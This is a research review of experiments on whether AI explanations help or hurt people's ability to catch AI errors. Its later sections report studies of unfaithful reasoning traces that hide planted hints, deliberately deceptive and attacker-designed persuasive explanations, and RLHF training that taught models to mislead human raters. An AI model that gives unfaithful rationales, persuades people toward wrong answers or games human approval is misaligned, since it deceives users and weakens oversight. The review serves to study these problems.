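Other researchers have found the same pattern with general questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and responses attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without supporting details, and with and without links to sources. Because everyone saw every kind of response, differences between people cannot explain the results.

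Supporting details made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than the details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied less on wrong answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that arose naturally in the AI's responses rather than adding them to otherwise identical text, so the contradictory explanations may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that people read at least some of what they saw.

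Experienced evaluators can be affected too. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment inside a real competition at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, decided which of 48 global health proposals should go on to the next round. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, or with such a recommendation plus a rationale.

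Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. Comparing the two kinds of help isolates the effect of the rationale. When GPT-4 applied subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting one on objective grounds. The results were similar for experts and volunteers.

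The difference may arise because evaluators can check an objective claim, such as whether an application is complete, but have to weigh a subjective one. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale. But the evaluators chose how much to click, so those who already doubted the recommendation may have looked harder.

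Following the AI more often is harmful only if the extra agreement is with bad recommendations. A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports 3,002 decisions. Evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those who had no AI help, but adding rationales brought no further improvement. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

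The newest version of the study is less favourable to rationales. It concludes that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). Rationales also led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have passed. Both versions found that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions, but they differ on whether people who saw rationales still did better than people without AI. Both rely on judgments about which proposals were good, because nobody yet knows which rejected projects would have succeeded.

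### Experiments that found little or no harm

In some experiments, written explanations did not clearly make people accept more wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people overrode wrong advice slightly less often when they saw explanations, but the result is compatible with both a true drop of 5 points and no drop. Across right and wrong advice together, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with an interval from no effect to a 33% increase.

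The song-contest experiment described earlier found no increase either, but its participants hardly ever changed their first guess. In the nurse-scheduling study, explanations did not significantly change how often planners accepted advice, but the layout may have been part of the cause. Rollwagen and colleagues report that three participants missed the explanations entirely and two others found them too wordy, so we can learn little from this result about the effect of more prominent explanations.

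*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared written explanations that differed in how persuasive they were. People followed the AI somewhat more often when they saw explanations but, as with the beer reviews, their overall accuracy was about the same as with the AI's predictions alone. Some early evidence suggested that the more persuasive versions helped less or even made decisions worse.

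Small effects on how people handle wrong answers are hard to detect because a reasonably accurate AI gives few wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 40% to 35%, an experiment needs roughly 1,500 decisions on wrong answers in each group, even if every decision comes from a different person. Khanna and colleagues had just over 500 in each. A null result from a smaller experiment is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe. Small experiments that find harm tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance.

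Combining experiments helps with this problem only if they report right and wrong answers separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to this gap. That fits the individual experiments in which explanations had little average effect, but it doesn't rule out harm on wrong answers, because Vaccaro and colleagues analysed overall performance. If explanations raised people's accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was wrong, an experiment with equal numbers of each would show no overall effect.

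### How general is the effect?

The most consistent finding is that written rationales make people follow an AI more often. Studies have found this among medical students, online workers and evaluators experienced in the task, and with several language models. The increase is not universal and is often small.

The evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong answers is weaker. Khanna et al. and Kim et al. found this directly, as did Bansal et al. on two of their three tasks. The results of the MIT Solve competition also support it, if we accept the expert panel's view of which proposals were good. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, and several other experiments were too small or too imprecise to settle the question.

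The evidence on heatmaps and other feature attributions is more mixed. Highlighting words increased errors with beer reviews but reduced them with book reviews, and heatmaps made no clear difference to clinicians using a biased model. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which family doctors and members of the public judged skin images. Explanations seemed to do more harm than good in some situations. Results for one kind of explanation may not hold for another.

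How easily people can check an answer probably matters more than whether they are experts. Experts at MIT Solve were swayed about as much as volunteers when the criteria were subjective, while online workers coped well with an AI whose mistakes about book reviews were obvious. A loan officer can check an applicant's stated income against a payslip more easily than they can judge whether a business plan is "too ambitious". For judgments like the second, a bank should expect a well-written explanation to lead the officer to accept somewhat more of the model's mistakes, and should measure how many more before relying on the officer to catch them.

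## When do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations help people catch an AI's errors when they make checking an answer much easier than working it out from scratch, but only if the person can recognise a right answer. The clearest evidence that the effort of checking matters comes from experiments with mazes.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answer have often chosen to rely on it, though not always consciously. They could instead make the effort to engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort but sometimes produces a wrong answer.

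A simple version of the calculation shows when checking is worth it. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who relies on it earns 40 cents on average. Someone who always finds the right answer by checking earns 50 cents, so checking pays if the effort feels like a loss of less than 10 cents. In general, it pays when

effort of checking < (1 − p) × V

where p is the AI's accuracy and V is the value of a right answer. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it brings the effort below this limit. It makes no difference if checking was already easy enough, or if checking is still too much work with the explanation. The limit also shrinks as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, checking pays only if the effort feels like less than one cent.

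Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in a series of studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The first three studies shared some participants. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilot tests did about as well (83.5%). The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

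| What the study varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with and without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference on smaller ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | People over-relied less with the highlighted path |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | People over-relied less when the mistake was more obvious |
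| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | People over-relied less with the larger bonus |
| The pay people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | People gave up more for help with larger mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

The published estimates appear to be on a logarithmic odds scale. If so, the highlighted path reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer on the largest mazes by a factor of about 6 in the first study and about 12 in the bonus study. The larger bonus reduced them by a factor of about 2.5. Written directions for the same path did no better than the answer alone, probably because tracing them through the maze took a lot of work. They also did no detectable harm, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an answer more.

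The evidence that explanations make no difference on easy mazes is weaker. For the smallest mazes, the 95% interval ranges from a fivefold increase in the odds of accepting a wrong answer to a ninefold decrease. For the medium-sized mazes, the estimate suggests a benefit.

In the most striking result, nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path turned blue after going through a wall. But only 15 people saw this version, and each saw only three wrong answers. The colour change also showed people where the AI had gone wrong, and a real system that could detect its own illegal move could withdraw the answer instead.

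In the last study, people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment based on these choices until the two options seemed equally attractive. People valued the explanation about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and valued highlighting about 19 credits more than written directions. These amounts are approximate. As printed, the adjustment rule would lower the payment to 25 credits after someone chose the explanation once, then raise it to 37.5 if they chose it again.

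### Which answers can people check?

Explanations work unusually well for mazes. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) compare mazes to computer science problems whose solutions can take a very long time to find but are quick to check. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer in this way.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time sorts images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanation always shows whether the AI is right, the person can accept its correct answers and sort the other images themselves. Their accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

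A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless for checking the answer. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, although an illegal path doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit gives little information about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, but they did not test this.

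The same is true of highlighted text. If the highlight is a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, a reader can confirm where he was born from that sentence alone. If the highlight is a film review's praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the review is positive, because the writer may have hated everything else.

Fok and Weld call it "plausible but wrong" when the AI makes a mistake for a reason that sounds sensible. A bad explanation can also lead the reader to reject a right answer.

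To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The team did better in five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer, and failed to do so in 21 cases where it didn't. In the other three, the team did better even though people couldn't verify the answer, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

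A loan officer can therefore check the facts behind a refusal but not the prediction itself. No explanation can show whether the applicant will repay, because that depends partly on things that have not happened yet, such as an illness or a lost job.

### Hard to work out or hard to decide?

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the maze results. In its experiment, explanations helped on easy decisions and possibly did harm on the hardest. Two hundred people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

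Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the most popular answer gets only 20%, the share expected from random guessing among five professions. The biographies' scores ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the most popular answer, to 0.66, where 47% did.

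People accepted more wrong answers from the AI on harder biographies, and the increase was steeper for those who saw highlights. In the fitted model, highlights lowered the odds of accepting the AI's mistake by a factor of about 2.4 on the easiest biography and raised them by a factor of about 1.4 on the hardest. The effect changed direction at a difficulty score of about 0.5, where 60% of people agreed without help.

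The effect of highlights changed significantly with the difficulty of the biography (p = .039). But when Zhang and colleagues grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference in any group between people who saw highlights and people who didn't. There is reasonable evidence that highlights become less useful as decisions get harder, but little evidence that they do harm on the hardest ones.

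We can largely reconcile these results with the maze experiments because "hard" means something different in each. A large maze is hard because it takes a lot of work, but anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. A biography is hard when more than one profession fits, as it might for a surgeon who teaches at a university, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting "university" shows why the AI chose "professor" but doesn't help a reader who can't tell whether that is right. Explanations can save people work, but people still usually need enough knowledge to judge the answer.

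This account also fits the book-review experiment, where the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. It does not explain why highlights seemed to help on easy biographies but not on easy mazes. Perhaps a strange highlighted word exposed some of the AI's mistakes at a glance. The results for the smallest mazes are too imprecise to rule out a similar benefit. Neither experiment varied both kinds of difficulty, so this account still needs a direct test.

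### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persuasion Paradox* that rationales did much better on one kind of task than another. The study began with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of patterns.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or a rationale from a language model.

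| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer produced the whole gain in accuracy, while confidence rose only after the explanation. That rise was statistically significant (p = .010) but small, and seeing the puzzle a third time might have raised confidence even without an explanation. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of explanations on accuracy.

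The second experiment gave 100 people ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. People working alone got 24.6% right. The other groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. People who saw only the AI's answers got 53.5% right, those who also saw heatmaps got 55.0%, and those who also saw rationales got 57.0%. The fifth group saw the model's probability for each of the eight possible answers and got 60.5% right.

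Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, or how often people rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one. The table includes their third experiment, in which 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six and wrong on four.

| Task and what people saw with the answer | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
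|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people shown rationales followed more of the AI's right answers than people shown probabilities, but recovered from fewer of its mistakes. If these rates stayed the same with a better AI, people shown rationales would be more accurate overall once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

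These results don't support the claim in the paper's first public version that probabilities produced significantly higher accuracy and error recovery than explanations. Accuracy with probabilities and with rationales differed by seven right answers out of 200. The revision gives p = .055 for the difference in recovery, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

The first version also treated an automatic rule as a sixth group in its statistical tests. This rule accepted the AI's answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next highest, and otherwise used the person's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the rule's 69.5% accuracy by applying it to the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, so nobody worked with the rule itself. The revision presents it only as a benchmark.

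A more basic problem, shown in an appendix to the revision, is that the rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a different model, each with its own ten puzzles. People may have recovered from fewer mistakes with rationales simply because Claude's wrong answers were harder to spot. Each recovery figure comes from 20 people's responses to only four wrong answers. The researchers also did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

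On the logic questions, rationales from ChatGPT-5 raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. People who saw them recovered from more of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate than the AI, which got 60% right. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit a verbal task better than a visual puzzle, where readers have to turn the words back into shapes. The result also fits the argument about verification, because readers can check each step of a rationale against the passage.

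Another possible reason for the gain is that the rationales covered every option. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to explain how each one related to the question, and used its text unedited. People who read the rationales may therefore have seen the case for the right answer even when the AI had chosen a wrong one. The gain may have come more from comparing the options than from reading a well-written argument for a single answer.

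The paper also reports the same statistical test result for accuracy and error recovery on the logic questions, which is probably an error. The 24-point gain is large enough to justify repeating the study with the same questions in every group and a rationale that covers only the AI's answer.

### Design remedies and their costs

If people accept wrong answers because checking takes effort, a designer can make checking easier or make accepting an answer harder. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a design guideline based on Fok and Weld's argument, recommends explanations that help people check the answer. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with the system's actual users.

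*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One design made them answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

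Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to those who don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed fewer correct suggestions. Everyone who had AI help could also see explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether forcing people to think works better with or without them.

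Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also reports an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of a solution than when shown no explanation, and least when shown the complete solution. That fits the cost model if a complete solution is easier to check than a partial one.

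*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Answering first also does not always protect people from persuasive explanations. The medical students in the drug-advice experiment answered first, but explanations of wrong advice still misled them.

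A fact-checking system can show the documents behind its verdict, which makes checking easier without slowing everyone down. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same page. People chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

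Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people rarely clicked on links to outside sources. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

Written explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict. People used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of uncertainty. But explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Less checking did no detectable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents. It could do more harm if an explanation left out a passage that counted against the verdict, since fewer people would find it.

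The experiment doesn't show that evidence reduces over-reliance, because it had no comparison group without access to the documents. Some participants also treated statistics as a sign of reliability, even though they couldn't tell where the numbers came from because Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources. People who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less, so those who most need to check the AI may benefit least from the documents.

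*Adjust for Trust* describes a system that changes its explanations based on how much the user trusts it. In the paper's experiments, members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

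The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When people with low trust had first disagreed with the AI, supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. In similar cases with high trust, reasons against the answer reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Accuracy improved in both situations. Supporting reasons were less useful when everyone saw them all the time, and showing them this way lowered the doctors' accuracy.

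Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation also reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. Trying to persuade people whenever their trust is low is also risky, because low trust may be justified. One version of the AI was right only 64% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone (67%), but the system still gave doubters extra reasons to believe it.

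The system would also be hard to use outside an experiment. It relied on people reporting their trust after every decision, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour. Participants learned the right answer immediately after each problem and adjusted their trust accordingly. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays, and never finds out whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

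## What if the explanation is unfaithful or written to persuade?

A loan officer can check whether an explanation's claims are true, but not whether they influenced the AI's answer. Suppose a bank's language model reads the whole application and writes a rationale for each refusal. The rationale "income is low for a loan of this size" may be true, and the refusal may be right, even if the model refused because of the applicant's postcode.

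Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation and a right answer can have an unfaithful one. Sometimes a person has set out to mislead the user. Wrong answers, unfaithful explanations and deliberate deception therefore need separate tests.

| Problem | Loan example | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
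| The answer is wrong, and the explanation faithfully describes the mistake | The model reads a weekly wage as a monthly one, refuses the loan and cites low income | Give people real wrong answers with and without explanations, and count how many they catch |
| The answer is right, but the explanation is unfaithful | The model refuses someone who would have defaulted. It cites income, but the postcode decided the answer | Change only the postcode and see whether the answer changes |
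| Someone has designed the explanation to mislead | A broker who earns a fee per loan makes the system write convincing reasons to approve bad applicants | In a trial with no real loans, compare wrong answers that have misleading explanations, ordinary ones or none |

Experiments that score only people's decisions would miss an unfaithful explanation of a correct answer, because people who follow that answer decide correctly. The harm comes later, when the applicant appeals on the wrong grounds or the model refuses a reliable borrower from the same postcode.

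### How a model can give a reason it did not use

A language model produces text piece by piece, each based on all the text before it. If the officer asks why it refused the loan, it produces the reply the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model has no access to how it reached the refusal. The reply is therefore likely to resemble the reasons people usually give for refusing loans, whether or not those reasons applied here.

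A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it, but may still leave out the deciding factor. The model processes the whole file at every step, so a postcode can make "refuse" more likely without appearing in the trace. The model may also settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning afterwards. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports this pattern from earlier research on models' internal activity.

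### Planting a cause and looking for it in the trace

Researchers rarely know the true cause of an answer, so they often plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option.

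The models switched to the option suggested by a text hint in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An AI judge produced these figures by deciding whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of AI judges.

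| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
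| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Many traces probably mentioned it but presented other reasons as decisive. A reader would learn that the opinion was in the prompt but not that it had changed the answer.

These rates also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some switches may have been chance, and a trace isn't unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect. Switches to the hinted option occurred in about 3% of runs when it was moved to the top of the list without adding any text, and in about 11% with the hint about an earlier conversation, so chance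 could account for perhaps a quarter of the switches after that hint.

Users who see only the final answer get even less information. In a rougher count based only on keywords, hints appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short final answer may not have room to explain what influenced it.

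All of these hints led to wrong answers. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds generally, traces are least faithful when the answer is right and nobody has a reason to investigate.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. The system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator picks out something unexpected, edits the prompt and collects more responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code that produces random numbers, mostly because the code's two inputs had misleading names. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were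 called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

The same method detected unfaithful traces in reasoning models without planted hints. A bank could use it on its own system by changing the postcode in a file, running the model 30 times and comparing the share of refusals. A full investigation of one behaviour cost Karvonen and colleagues about one or two dollars.

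Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model's answers vary from run to run and that even removing a comma can change them. The bank could address the first problem by running each test several times, and the second by also making trivial edits and checking that changing the postcode has a clearly larger effect. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points.

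A bank could also misread a test in which the decision doesn't change. If low income and a short time in the job are each enough for a refusal, correcting only one of them still results in a refusal, even though both are real reasons.

### Why readers can't see the difference

The officer sees one file, one answer and one explanation. Even by reading them carefully, the officer can't tell whether the explanation is faithful, because that also requires knowing what the model would have done with a different file.

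Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can follow a reasoning trace. To find which sentences affected a later one, they removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later one again. Then they asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

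In one example, about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, the trace contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters". Removing the obvious candidate for its source, an earlier sentence giving the same distance, made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote next. The experiment shows that people can't tell what produced a particular sentence in simple arithmetic problems, but not that they would misjudge the main reason for an answer.

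Explanations carry some information about what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had its explanations, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

People seem to benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Practice may explain some of that rise, but the participants had little reason to feel so much surer.

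Tools for reading a model's internal activity don't yet solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three such tools, and none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

### Longer explanations

If readers can't see what produced an answer, they may judge it by features such as length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. The researchers varied how certain each response sounded and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, one of the three models, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

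Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

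The longer explanations contained more content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra words. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, and an expert might have made better use of the details. But a longer rationale is likely to make a loan officer who can't check those details more confident without improving their judgment.

Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses that sounded unsure when the model's own probability was low and sure when it was high. People were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones in these cases, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

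### Explanations designed to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, separated the effect of a deceptive explanation from that of a wrong answer. They asked 589 participants to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false, and participants could change their ratings. About half of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. For 300 of the participants, the AI also gave an explanation with each verdict.

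Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict, which alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Danry and colleagues found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, but they had not planned this comparison. If someone already rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being more persuasive.

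Another 610 people rated trivia, and at least one item was mislabeled. The researchers counted the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations that an attacker might use to defend wrong answers. Each of 205 people saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations designed to persuade.

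Fan and colleagues emphasise that people trusted wrong answers (4.53) nearly as much as right ones (4.59), but this comparison covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they based on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap was 1.3 points when people relied on what they already knew.

Trust also depended on the question's difficulty and subject. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98) but slightly more on hard ones. In biology, medicine and health, they rated their trust in wrong answers at 5.10 and in right answers at 4.76, compared with 3.95 and 4.98 in mathematics and logic. This fits the earlier evidence that explanations are safest when people can check them.

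The experiment can't show how much trust the persuasive writing added, because no one saw the same wrong answers with ordinary explanations or with none. The experiment also measured trust rather than reliance.

Explanations not designed to deceive can also leave people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's help reported average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. People who saw only retrieved passages were more confident than those who saw only a written explanation, so written explanations were not the only source of overconfidence.

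### Does training on approval teach models to persuade?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a good argument from a bad one that sounds good, this process may reward persuasion.

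In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They trained two models for the stories and one for programming, each with a different source of rewards. People judged the responses under a time limit. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of responses that were correct. The share of wrong responses that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for one story model, from 47% to 70% for the other, and from 30% to 48% for the programming model.

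Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the training. The code had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model, which predicted the ratings, was never given the stories, so it could not reliably reward correct answers. As a result, the training rewarded little except sounding right.

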